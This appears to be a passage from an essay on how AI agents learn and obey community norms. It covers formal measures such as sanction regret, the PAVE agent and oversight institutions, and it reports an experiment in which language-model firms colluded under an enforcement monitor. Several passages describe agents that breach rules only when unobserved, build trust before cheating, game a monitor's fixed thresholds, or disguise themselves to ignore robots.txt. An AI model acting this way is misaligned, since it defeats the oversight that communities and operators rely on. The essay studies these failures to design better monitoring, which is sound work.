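- A classification C(s, a), which is 1 if the group counts action a in situation s as punishable, and 0 if it doesn't.
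- A sanctioning scheme σᵢ(s, a) for each member i, which gives the probability of each response she might make. After seeing someone water at night, for example, she might refuse a cart with probability 0.8 and do nothing with probability 0.2.

A joint policy π* is a plan for every member that puts C and σ into practice. It is an equilibrium if no member can do better by changing only her own plan. With Vᵢ for member i's expected total payoff, this means that for every other plan πᵢ,

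Vᵢ(π*ᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ).

Together, C, σ and π* make up a normative environment, θ (theta). The newcomer doesn't know θ, so it assigns a probability b(θ) to each possibility. When it does a and then observes o, it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × Pr(o | θ, a).

The village newcomer already reasoned this way when she saw bare heads punished. Hadfield and colleagues add a decision about what to do next, which they model as a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process*. The agent's situation now includes its own beliefs, so the process can be written as (S × B, A, T, R, γ), where S contains the situations, B the possible beliefs, A the actions, T the rules for how situations and beliefs change, R the reward and γ the discount factor. If θ is the true environment, the reward for an action is its material payoff minus the expected loss from sanctions:

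R_θ(s, a) = r(s, a) − E[loss from sanctions | s, a, θ].

Because an agent's beliefs are part of the situation, it can value an action for what it will learn from it. For example, it might leave a star out of one message, risking one silence in response, to find out whether it can stop typing stars permanently.

An agent with policy πⱼ is *ε-normatively competent* if it does almost as well as an agent that knew θ from the start. Let μ (mu) be a probability distribution over the environments it might enter. Then, on average over μ,

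E[max_π V_θ(π)] − E[V_θ(πⱼ)] ≤ ε.

The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the more competent the agent. Even a perfect learner may not be able to reduce ε to zero. Suppose half of all villages punish anyone who approaches the well from the left, and the other half punish anyone who approaches from the right. Each punishment is a loss of 4. A newcomer that can learn the rule only by being punished loses 4 in half of the villages, or 2 on average, so ε can't be below 2. A signpost showing the rule at the well would remove this limit. Hadfield and colleagues hope that human groups share enough structure, including dense rules and legible institutions, for agents to become highly competent.

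Because ε is an average, it can be small even if the loss in one village is very large. An agent that lost nothing in 99 villages and 200 in the hundredth would also have an ε of 2.

Compliance has a separate measure, *sanction regret*, which is how many more punishable acts the agent commits than it would under the equilibrium policy:

SR(πⱼ) = E[Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ) | πⱼ] − E[Σₜ γᵗC(sₜ, aₜ) | π*ⱼ].

The sum counts every act that C labels punishable, whether or not anybody saw it.

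### Ten nights at the well

Suppose that an agent could take extra water on ten nights. Each time, the water is worth 1, and a breach that a neighbor sees brings a loss of 4. Somebody is awake on six of the nights. The villagers can't tell which six, so they expect to lose 1.4 by taking water and they leave it alone. Three AI agents have better hearing and can tell. Without discounting, their records are:

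| Agent | Breaches seen | Breaches unseen | Payoff from breaches | Sanction regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes water on the four unwatched nights | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Never takes extra water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes water once, by mistake, on a watched night | 1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

The first two agents avoid every sanction, but only the second has no sanction regret. A village that judged newcomers by the punishments they received would trust the first agent more than the third, which made one honest mistake.

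The first agent is also the most competent of the three by the formal definition, because it does exactly what an agent would do if it knew everything about the village and cared only about water and sanctions. The second agent falls short of this standard by 4. Competence therefore doesn't guarantee compliance, and wherever an agent can gain by breaking a rule unseen, complying lowers its measured competence unless its designers also reward it for complying.

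Hadfield and colleagues compare compliance to Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*. Smith thought that a moral person imagines how a fair and well-informed observer would judge her conduct. She wants to avoid deserving blame, even when nobody will ever blame her. The second agent behaves as though such a spectator were at the well every night. But Smith's spectator is fair, whereas sanction regret assumes only an observer who sees everything and applies C, whatever C is.

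The measure also depends on what the villagers do. If they too could tell which nights were unwatched, they would take water on those nights, since in equilibrium nobody can gain by changing their plan. The baseline would then include four breaches, and the first agent's sanction regret would be 0. This matters for AI agents because they may be able to evade enforcement in ways that people can't. To detect such evasion, the baseline has to be what members with ordinary abilities do. It would be simpler to count the agent's breaches without subtracting a baseline.

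Another problem is that discounting gives later breaches less weight. If γ is 0.9, four breaches on the first four nights give a sanction regret of about 3.4, but the same breaches on the last four nights give only 1.8. An agent that behaves well until people trust it therefore gets a better score than one that cheats immediately, even though it is probably more dangerous.

A low score can also result from an agent's inability to break the rule. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested whether six language models would uphold a safety principle when their task instructions conflicted with it. When adherence was high, it was often more because a model failed at the task than because it chose to respect the principle. Similarly, an agent that can't work the pump can't steal water. Compliance is evidence of trustworthiness only if the agent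 could have broken the rule and gained by doing so.

Knowing a rule also doesn't give an agent a reason to keep it. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that learn and maintain shared norms without any sanctions, but explicitly leaves open what would motivate them to comply. More information about enforcement may even make agents less likely to comply. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models and found that stating the penalty for a breach can lead a model to treat a legal duty as a calculation that favors breaking the law. This won't be true of every model, because different groups of models fit different theories of compliance, but it is a difficulty for a method that teaches agents to estimate penalties.

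### The same skills can hide a breach

Hadfield and colleagues list five capabilities that a competent agent needs. They imagine an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer, with little human supervision because there are thousands of suppliers. A supplier that has been delivering late wants another contract. It might offer a lower price, or offer to send money to the agent's own crypto wallet. An honest agent and a corrupt one would both benefit from the same five capabilities:

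| Capability | What it involves | How a cheat could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and attributing feedback | Noticing a revoked certificate or a drop in orders, and working out which action caused it | Learning which breaches people notice |
| Counterfactual norm reasoning | Predicting how people would react to an action, such as raising prices during a shortage | Finding the version of the action that nobody will object to in time |
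| Normative meta-learning | Learning what sanctions have in common across groups, so that each new group is easier to understand | Learning where enforcement is usually weak |
| Seeking normative information | Finding the institution that classifies acts, and asking it about doubtful cases | Finding out what the institution can't check |
| Principal-agent alignment | Telling a deliberate challenge to a norm from an accidental breach, and warning the person it works for about the likely reaction | Passing off a convenient breach as a matter of principle |

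The paper doesn't include the right-hand column, but it does warn that a highly competent agent could depart from a community's norms in ways that are hard to detect.

Existing experiments test some of these capabilities more than others. The hidden-norm debates mostly tested attribution, and the orchard experiment tested whether a newcomer could find the right chieftain. Neither tested whether an agent could challenge a norm openly. The works in progress listed in Hadfield's academic CV (2026) include two benchmarks of how well agents adapt to varying norms, but none of the listed titles mentions compliance.

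An agent can also gain trust it doesn't deserve by fitting in. Villagers who see a newcomer wear its hat every day may conclude that it also leaves the water alone. That inference is reasonable when the newcomer is a person, because people can't easily behave one way when watched and another way when alone. But an agent could, with little effort, follow every visible rule because it expects the villagers to reason this way.

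The first two agents at the well behave identically on the six watched nights, so ordinary watching, even for six hundred nights, would not correct the villagers' beliefs about which agent they have.

They could instead watch in secret. If somebody is hidden nearby with probability q on a night that seems unwatched, taking water brings an average of 1 − 4q, which is negative once q is above 1/4. This protects the water if the agent can't detect the hidden observer. It doesn't make the agent trustworthy in Hadfield and colleagues' sense, because the agent would start stealing again once the checks became too rare.

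### When the enforced rule is harmful

So far, the rule has been worth keeping. Suppose instead that the village refuses to sell bread to a family from the next valley. Each of the 20 households loses 3 a week in trade. Anyone who sells to the family loses 1 to each of the other 19 households, and so does anyone who keeps dealing with a seller. Every household would be richer without the rule, but a household that breaks it alone gains 3 and loses 19.

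Boyd and Richerson's 1992 finding that punishment can sustain almost any behavior applies to this village too. If being punished is bad enough, a strategy of punishing both offenders and non-punishers is evolutionarily stable, whether or not the rule benefits the group. This means that a few individuals who behave differently will do worse, so their behavior won't spread. An observer therefore can't infer from reliable punishment that a rule does any good, though the result doesn't show that harmful rules are as likely to arise as useful ones.

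A newcomer that correctly predicts what this village punishes will refuse to sell bread to the family. Its ε can be close to zero and its sanction regret exactly zero. Hadfield and colleagues also want AI agents to take part in third-party punishment, because people would have less reason to obey laws and norms if the AI agents that replaced their human partners didn't punish violations. That is a good argument for agents that refuse to deal with fraudulent suppliers, but in this village it would require the newcomer to shun the one baker who sells the family bread.

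*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) emphasizes that a sanction signals what is normative to everyone who sees it or hears about it through gossip. Each AI agent that shunned the baker would therefore teach onlookers that the village still means to enforce the rule, and a thousand such agents could keep the rule in force after most people had stopped caring about it.

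An institution can be authoritative without being *legitimate*, that is, without having a right to people's obedience. Hadfield and colleagues are aware of this and write of "fair" punishment and "appropriate" institutions in their prose, but C and σ contain no term for fairness or appropriateness.

In one of their cases, a government tells private employers to fire workers who oppose decrees that the legislature hasn't endorsed. They see ordinary people's refusal to go along as an important defense of democracy. But an AI agent that ran the hiring department and acted only on predicted punishment might fire the workers, since the government may well punish an employer who refuses. Sanction regret doesn't settle the matter either, because what counts as a breach depends on which institution most employers follow. Firing the workers is a breach if most still follow the law, but if most have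 begun to follow the government, the group's working classification may have changed and refusing may now be the breach. Sanction regret is least helpful while people are still fighting over which institution to obey.

### Do the legal attributes keep out harmful rules?

Hadfield and Weingast's legal attributes offer some protection, for example against secret or retroactive rules. But they are conditions for a stable legal order, and an unjust order can also be stable.

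The bread rule could have nearly all of them. The village could publish it, keep it for decades, apply it to every seller alike and appoint an elder to settle doubtful cases. Universality wouldn't protect the family, because the village can punish offenders without the family's help, just as the elite in Hadfield and Weingast's example didn't need the peasant. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar objection to Lon Fuller's list. He argued that a government could satisfy such principles and still do great wrong.

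Hadfield and colleagues therefore require more than legal attributes of a *democratic* order. Its main classification institution must reflect values such as everyone's equal worth and dignity, listen to the members and ultimately be under their control. These conditions count against the bread rule if the family are members. But they come from a view about what makes rule legitimate, and that view does not follow from the equilibrium or the legal attributes. To check whether an order meets these conditions, an agent would need to do more than watch whom the village punishes.

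### What else could guide an agent?

There is still a strong case for following the community's rules. People disagree about which rules are unjust, and an AI developer has no special right to decide for them. If one company's model runs in millions of agents and concludes that some rule is pointless, the rule could disappear without anybody voting on it. Every copy would also share the model's mistakes, whereas one villager's mistake has limited influence on the group. Hadfield and colleagues think that AI agents should at least not displace people's power to determine their own norms.

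This position needs a definition of the community's norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls behavior normative when many people who don't know one another consistently encourage it, or discourage the alternative, because others have done so before. That seems a good description of how norms work, but it would also make refusing service to a minority normative in any country where strangers reliably frown on serving them. An agent can use the definition to work out what people expect, but anyone who uses it as a guide to conduct needs a further reason to meet that expectation.

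An agent could instead ask why a rule exists. Sydney Levine and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2025, called *resource-rational contractualism*. Contractualism is the view that people should act on terms that everyone affected could agree to under suitable conditions. Working out such terms takes a lot of effort, so the agent would normally rely on shortcuts, such as existing rules, and reason more carefully when a case is unusual or important. It would leave the well alone at night but draw water to put out a fire, since nobody who agreed to the rule would want the village to burn. It would presumably reject the bread rule, because the family would never have agreed to it.

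This is an attractive answer to harmful rules, but it is less reliable for silly ones. An agent that looks for a purpose may find none in the hat rule and stop wearing a hat, although the rule may help people see whether their neighbors still enforce any rules. The agent might also misjudge what others would agree to, especially if it benefits from the answer. For example, the first agent at the well would also say that the others would surely let it have the water.

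Fixed principles leave less room for such excuses. A model trained never to deny people food because of where they come from would sell the bread however angry the neighbors became. But nobody can write enough principles in advance. Hadfield considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient, and even a sensible general rule can misfire, as it did when the image generator was asked for German soldiers. The ICML 2026 talk *Normative alignment* also describes prohibitions as brittle in open-ended environments, and recommends anchoring agents in "thick" value concepts. Philosophers use this term for concepts, such as cruelty, that both describe and evaluate an act.

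Trained judgment is a more flexible alternative. In *Alignment is normative competence in action*, MINT Research Lab at Johns Hopkins University assesses "normative competence" by asking whether a model notices what matters, connects its reasons to features of the case, turns those reasons into a verdict and makes judgments that fit together. This is quite different from skill at predicting sanctions. The lab doesn't primarily test whether the verdict is right, because reasonable people disagree about that. By this standard, an agent could be competent and refuse to obey the village. But good reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct, since an agent might write an excellent argument against stealing water and then steal it.

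Values that never change carry a risk of their own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants learn their values and also influence them. If V is a person's current values and M the assistant's model of them, then at each step

M(t + 1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t),

and the assistant pulls the person back toward M with strength α. Suppose that λ is 0.1, and that someone's values jump from 0 to 1 and stay there. After ten steps, the assistant's model has covered only about 65% of the distance. In the meantime, it is encouraging her to return to what she used to think. She may not notice a problem, because in this model people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both have lost touch with a changing society. Tomašev and colleagues call the danger *value lock-in*.

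The model is less useful for deciding whether an agent should accept a new norm. It measures people's well-being by how closely their values match what society currently rewards, so it assumes that adapting to society is good. If the village adopted the bread rule, a baker who objected would score worse. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society may sometimes be morally necessary.

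### A fire and a red light

An agent could also follow rules by default and break one when it has a good enough reason. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built a generative agent that does this with four modules: Perception, Assessment, Verdict and Emulation.

Perception lists what the agent can see, including hazards, other people's behavior and the distance to any official. Assessment then scores the situation from 1 to 100 on five measures. The first four are the risk of punishment, how many people nearby are complying, how strongly people would disapprove of a breach, and the benefit of breaking the rule. The fifth, ℓ, is the legitimacy of the breach, not of an institution. It depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the breach is as small as possible, and whether there is no permitted way to get the same result.

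The Verdict module compares ℓ with a threshold τ (tau). If ℓ is below τ, the agent must comply, however useful or safe a breach would be. This requirement is meant to prevent what the first agent at the well does. Emulation carries out the decision, limits any breach to the rule that stands in the way, and shows the act to nearby agents.

Yehia and colleagues tested ten such agents in a simulated town, running each scenario five times. In the first scenario, a fire forces eight agents out of a café and toward a red light. The second adds traffic officers who tell people to hold back at two intersections. In the third, two commuters who are 15 minutes late for a meeting see others jaywalk. The table gives the GPT-4o results for the full system, a version without the gate, and an ordinary generative agent with memory and planning but none of the four modules.

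| | Full PAVE | No gate | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke traffic rules to escape the fire | 81% | Not reported | 12% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Followed officers' instructions | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Jaywalked when late, with no officer present | 4% | 39% | 58% |

PAVE agents returned to obeying traffic rules about four time steps after leaving the area of the fire. Two of these agents commuted through the same intersection the next morning and broke rules in only 3% to 8% of their decisions. Thirty human raters found PAVE's steps more plausible than the ordinary agent's, giving them an average score of 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary agent.

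The jaywalking result is the most relevant to compliance, because breaking the rule was convenient and punishment unlikely. Adding an officer who gave no instructions lowered the jaywalking rate from 58% to 42% for the ordinary agent, but only from 4% to 2% for PAVE. The PAVE commuters therefore behaved almost the same whether or not an officer was watching, as the second agent at the well does. The comparison without the gate suggests that the gate was largely responsible. But the gate is an instruction in a prompt, and the language model also calculates ℓ, so a model with the goal of getting the water could in principle give itself a high score.

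The fire result is a weaker argument for the gate. The ordinary agent used an older method of rating events, which gave high scores to socially unusual ones such as a break-up but rated the fire at about 29 out of 100. PAVE rated it at about 87. Some agents kept chatting or queued at the red light because of the low rating, so correcting that alone might have got most of them out of the café. The four language models in the study also date from 2024, and newer ones may need less help to recognize an emergency.

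PAVE and the community may disagree less than they seem to. C depends on the situation as well as the act, so a community can classify crossing on red as punishable on an ordinary day and acceptable during a fire. An agent that predicted this well would also cross during a fire, with no sanction regret. PAVE and the community conflict only if the community would still condemn the breach.

The bread rule is such a case, and PAVE might well get it right at first. Refusing bread does harm, selling a loaf is a small breach, and the family may have no permitted way to get food. But an officer might stand outside the bakery and forbid the sale. Yehia and colleagues count it as a success when agents obey an officer even though ℓ is above τ, and their agents did so 94% of the time. They didn't test whether an agent can recognize an order it should refuse. They also wrote their rules by hand and acknowledge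 leaving out disputed emergencies and conflicting authorities.

Whether an agent breaks a rule openly may matter as much as whether the breach is justified. Suppose one baker sells the family bread at the usual price, in daylight, and tells the neighbors why, while another sells it at night for double. Both have the same sanction regret, but the first gives the village a chance to argue with her or change the rule. Hadfield and colleagues allow for open breaches by asking agents to distinguish deliberate challenges from mistakes and to warn the people they work for. PAVE records a reason for every decision, and with GPT-4o the broken rule appeared in that reason for 94% of breaches during the fire. A measure of trustworthiness could use such records to count concealed breaches separately from declared ones, as long as somebody checks for breaches the agent didn't declare.

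## What institutions could AI agents consult about the rules?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue that AI agents need classification institutions they can query while they act. A baker who isn't sure whether the village would object to a sale can ask an elder, but an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer may face many such questions a day and has nobody to ask. The retailer can't foresee every situation when it writes the agent's instructions. Contracts between people also have gaps, and when law and custom don't fill them, people call a lawyer, ask a colleague or read about how others fared.

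The altar in the berry field was a very simple institution of this kind, with one color to look up. The retailer's agent would have to ask about acts nobody has listed and companies it has never dealt with.

### Three adaptations and one new institution

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose adapting three kinds of institution that already work online and adding a new one, the *Model Specification Institution* (MSI).

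| Institution | What it classifies | Who enforces the result | What exists today | What people would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate authority | Whether an agent is what it claims to be and meets a stated standard of behavior | The authority, which can revoke a certificate, and anyone who refuses to deal with uncertified agents | Certificates that verify the identity of websites | Tests of behavior, a check that the running agent matches its certificate, and a way for two agents to verify each other |
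| Reputation network | How reliably a trader has behaved | Traders who avoid anyone with a bad record | Ratings on shopping and gig-work platforms | A lasting link between an agent's identity and its conduct |
| Hash registry | Whether a particular file is on a list | Platforms that block or remove listed files | Lists of known child sexual abuse material, such as those of the organization Thorn | Lists for other purposes, such as teaching materials that parents and teachers have approved |
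| MSI | Whether a community accepts an act | People and agents who base their dealings on its answers | Only AI developers' own consultations with people they select | Juries or assemblies, a written standard, training examples and a live query service |

A certificate of an agent's good behavior would be harder to issue than a website's certificate, which mainly confirms that the site holds the right cryptographic key. For example, the agent that stole water only on unwatched nights would pass any test it recognized as one. A runtime check could reveal only whether an operator had swapped the model after certification.

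Reputation networks record what agents actually do, but only when somebody notices. They also depend on agents keeping the same names. If a bad rating would lose an agent 30 in future business but a new identity costs 5, the agent can avoid most of the loss by switching, unless traders are also wary of agents with no record.

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. A platform can compute an upload's hash and quickly check it against the list. This works well for known files, but it can't help an agent decide whether a supplier's new offer is a bribe.

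An MSI would answer such questions. A community would use fixed rules to select the members of a citizen assembly, expert panel or jury, who would write standards for agents' conduct. The institution would then produce examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct and train a *reward model*, a program that scores conduct by those standards. Developers could use this material to train their agents. While working, an agent could also read the standards or send the institution a question through its API, an interface through which one program queries another.

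### An official asks for a favor

In one of the paper's cases, a local elected official messages a retailer, urging it to stop buying from a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's agent for choosing suppliers reads the message. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell suppose that a retailers' trade association has set up an MSI, and that its members have promised to keep their agents from giving in to political pressure. They only sketch what happens next, so some of the steps here are illustrative.

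The agent should first check who sent the message, since anybody can sign an email with an official's name. A certificate for the official's office would expose a forgery. If the message is genuine, the agent still needs to know whether anyone looks to the official to decide whom retailers may buy from, because an official can have a title and still be ignored, as the chieftain was.

The agent then asks the association's MSI whether it may drop a supplier for opposing an official. The written standard is enough to answer no, because its general language against giving in to political pressure covers the case. The paper also considers two harder complaints that the official might make.

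| The supplier allegedly... | What the agent needs to find out | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| opposed the official's re-election | Does the rule against political pressure apply? | The written standard |
| used unfair labor practices | Has a court confirmed it? Are the labor rules themselves in dispute? | A state service that lists valid court orders, then a program that predicts how a jury would decide |
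| insulted a wealthy local resident | Is this a breach of civility, or would dropping the supplier be a favor to the rich? | A human jury, or the predictor if juries have already decided similar cases |

The answer also depends on what the agent includes in its question. The official may complain about labor practices *because* the supplier opposed her. If the agent asks only whether it may drop a supplier that mistreats workers, a jury might well say yes, even though the same jurors would object if they knew about the election. An agent that stands to gain from pleasing the official has a reason to leave the election out.

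An MSI can't fine anybody, so its answer has force only if other people act on it. Suppose the official offers the retailer a permit worth 50 for dropping the supplier. The retailer has 40 other suppliers, any of whom could be the next to annoy an official, and each could charge it 2 more after learning that it had given in. If all 40 do, the retailer loses 80 and is better off refusing the official, but if only 20 do, it loses 40 and is better off dropping the supplier. More than 25 have to raise their prices to make refusing the better choice. Suppliers who each judged the case for themselves could easily disagree, as the neighbors did about water and goats, and then too few would raise their prices.

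The association would therefore have to publish its rulings, perhaps without names, and the suppliers would need some way to learn that a retailer had ignored one.

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell expect institutions and competent agents to strengthen each other, since clear rulings help agents predict punishment, and agents' reactions give the rulings power. Getting started is difficult because nobody gains by following an institution that everyone else ignores. A trade association is a sensible place to begin, as its members can commit together and may win business by being known as subscribers. Where a community doesn't want compliance to be optional, Hadfield and colleagues suggest laws that require agents to comply and to avoid those who don't, much as banks must refuse to serve criminals.

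### Slow juries and captured ones

Human juries couldn't answer most of the agents' questions. If one agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and 1% are doubtful, it has 100 questions a day, so a jury that hears ten cases a day couldn't keep up with even that agent. The paper proposes predicting what a jury would decide and continually correcting the predictions with real cases. In practice, the agents would then obey the predictor, and juries would check a small sample of its answers.

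A shared predictor would also pass on its mistakes to every agent that consults it. If agents used it to decide whom to avoid, an innocent supplier could lose all its customers at once, so suppliers would need a quick way to appeal.

According to the paper, AI developers shouldn't choose the jurors, and democratic procedures should determine how they are selected, as the law does for judges and juries. This suits an institution run by a city or state. It suits the trade association less well, because the retailers would set the rules for choosing their own judges, and the suppliers might have no say.

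An institution that many agents obey also gives people a reason to try to control it. An official who can't sway one agent with an email might try to influence the selection of jurors instead. Voluntary membership gives retailers some protection because they can leave an institution that has become corrupt, but it also lets them look for the one whose rules suit them best.

Honest institutions may still disagree. In another of the paper's cases, a supplier's salesperson sends emails that disparage a racial group. One community might want agents to refuse to deal with the supplier, while another might consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to trade. If the retailer is in one community and the supplier in the other, the agent could get two prompt, correct answers that contradict each other. Human societies handle many such conflicts with a higher institution. The US Constitution, for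 example, lets religious groups shun members for immodest dress but doesn't let them break federal anti-discrimination law. Digital institutions would need a similar hierarchy, and agents would need to know each institution's place in it.

### License plates for agents

A ruling against an agent achieves little if nobody knows whom the agent works for. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) therefore proposes registering and identifying autonomous agents. Its other two proposals for new legal infrastructure are a register of the most advanced models and "regulatory markets", in which private companies would supply regulatory services. People could use an agent registry to find out whom to hold responsible for an agent, though agents couldn't use it to learn the rules. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that even private institutions such as credit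 rating agencies rely on legally defined identities, which AI agents don't have.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design for registering agents from an August 2026 workshop. An agent registers with an independent registry, which links it to its *principal*, the person or company it acts for, and issues an identifier that works like a license plate. A supplier the agent approaches can ignore the identifier, check that it is valid, or ask for more details, such as the underlying model, its test results and what the principal has authorized the agent to do. A neutral third party could keep the principal's name secret unless the agent caused harm and a legal process required disclosure. The designers think the system could start without new laws, because many of the technical standards already exist.

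People with bad intentions won't volunteer for a registry, so the proposal would require more identification for risky activities, such as opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesizing biological material. That should stop some of them, although Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu concede that agents shut out of ordinary finance could turn to cryptocurrencies. Agents can also split into copies or merge, so a registry would have to track which agents each one came from as well as its name.

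Privacy and reputation also conflict. The proposed identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login systems means that each website sees a different one, so that sites can't combine their records. If agent identifiers work this way, two suppliers cheated by the same agent wouldn't know it was the same one unless the registry connected their complaints.

Other schemes offer an incentive to register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for several tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, while standard registration also records its function, deployer, data access and degree of autonomy, and grants legal protections in return. The same paper notes that the European Union already requires registration for a narrow class of high-risk AI systems.

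### When a website shuts an agent out

Many websites already publish rules for machines in a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages they want automated visitors to leave alone. Compliance is voluntary. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that early AI agents such as PerplexityBot ignored these files and disguised themselves, and that sites responded with technical blocks, threats of bans and lawsuits.

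The paper's "normative infrastructure" consists of laws, norms and practices that would govern which sites agents may use. It doesn't include a service that agents could query about right and wrong. Pattison and colleagues defend three principles:

- *Delegation*: people who may use a site should ordinarily be able to send an agent to use it for them.
- *Transparency*: sites should disclose how they treat agents, and agents should identify themselves and show who authorized them.
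- *Proportional restriction*: sites should restrict agents only to address concrete risks, in the least restrictive way that works.

Transparency matters most for learning rules. If a site secretly slows an agent down, the agent has to guess why, like the newcomer in the debates who read "No response." If the site stated its policy, the agent could tell whether the site bans all agents or is penalizing it for sending too many requests.

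The principles allow sanctions. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating Wikipedia pages. Volunteers noticed, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, because hundreds of such agents could overwhelm the volunteers who review pages.

One objection is that giving agents access will also let in programs that collect training data. By one estimate, these programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic in 2025 as agents acting for users. Pattison and colleagues reply that sites may block any program that doesn't identify itself, and that an agent exceeds its user's authority if it also gathers training data. This reply holds only if identification is hard to fake. Platforms also object that they own their infrastructure and that US antitrust law doesn't generally oblige them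 to help rivals. The reply is that the law should change, and that it has long protected other tools that stand between a user and a site, such as screen readers and ad blockers.

Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular restriction was proportionate. The paper suggests legislatures and the US Federal Trade Commission for this role, and the Commission might treat secret blocking as a deceptive practice. Agents could hardly consult these institutions in the middle of a purchase.

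### A ban with fines and a ban without

The proposals so far rest on argument rather than experiments. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more mechanical institution, and researchers have tested a version of it in a simulated market. A public, machine-readable *manifest* lists the rules, the standings an agent can have (such as active, warned, fined or suspended), and what moves an agent from one standing to another. A monitoring system called the Oracle looks for violations, and a Controller imposes the penalties. The design doesn't rely on other agents to shun offenders, or on agents having moral commitments or caring about their reputation, as people do.

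The penalties have to outweigh what an agent can gain by breaking the rules. If p is the probability that a violation leads to a penalty, S the expected size of the penalty and Δπ the gain from the violation, deterrence requires

pS ≥ Δπ.

Suppose a firm earns 800 a round by competing and 1,000 by colluding. A fine of 35% of its profit from colluding is 350, which deters collusion if the firm expects to be fined at least 57% of the time. If the fine takes the whole profit, expecting to be fined 20% of the time is enough.

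Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. Two firms run by language models each chose how much of two goods to produce, and higher output lowered the price. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could divide the market by each specializing in one good. The researchers compared firms without rules, firms whose prompts contained a written ban on collusion, and firms under the Oracle and Controller. They ran each condition 90 times with six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

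| | No rules | Written ban | Ban with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference. When both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, the average rating was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93). Enforcement lowered the average rating for all six pairings. The Controller acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so enforcement didn't work by threat alone.

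The size of the benefit is less certain. The Oracle looked for specialization and goods dominated by one firm, and the researchers calculated the collusion rating from the same two measures. Firms could have learned to keep these measures low without competing much harder, and the researchers acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. Total profits were 16% lower than those of the firms without rules, but fines account for part of the difference, so it's unclear how much buyers would have gained.

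The firms under enforcement also received more information. Each round, they read a notice that gave their current standing, the penalties and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. A group that received the notices but paid no fines would show how much the fines added.

The firms also had an easier task than the newcomer in Skymeadow. The market's only institution issued the notices and its software applied the penalties, so no firm had to work out whose rules counted or help enforce them.
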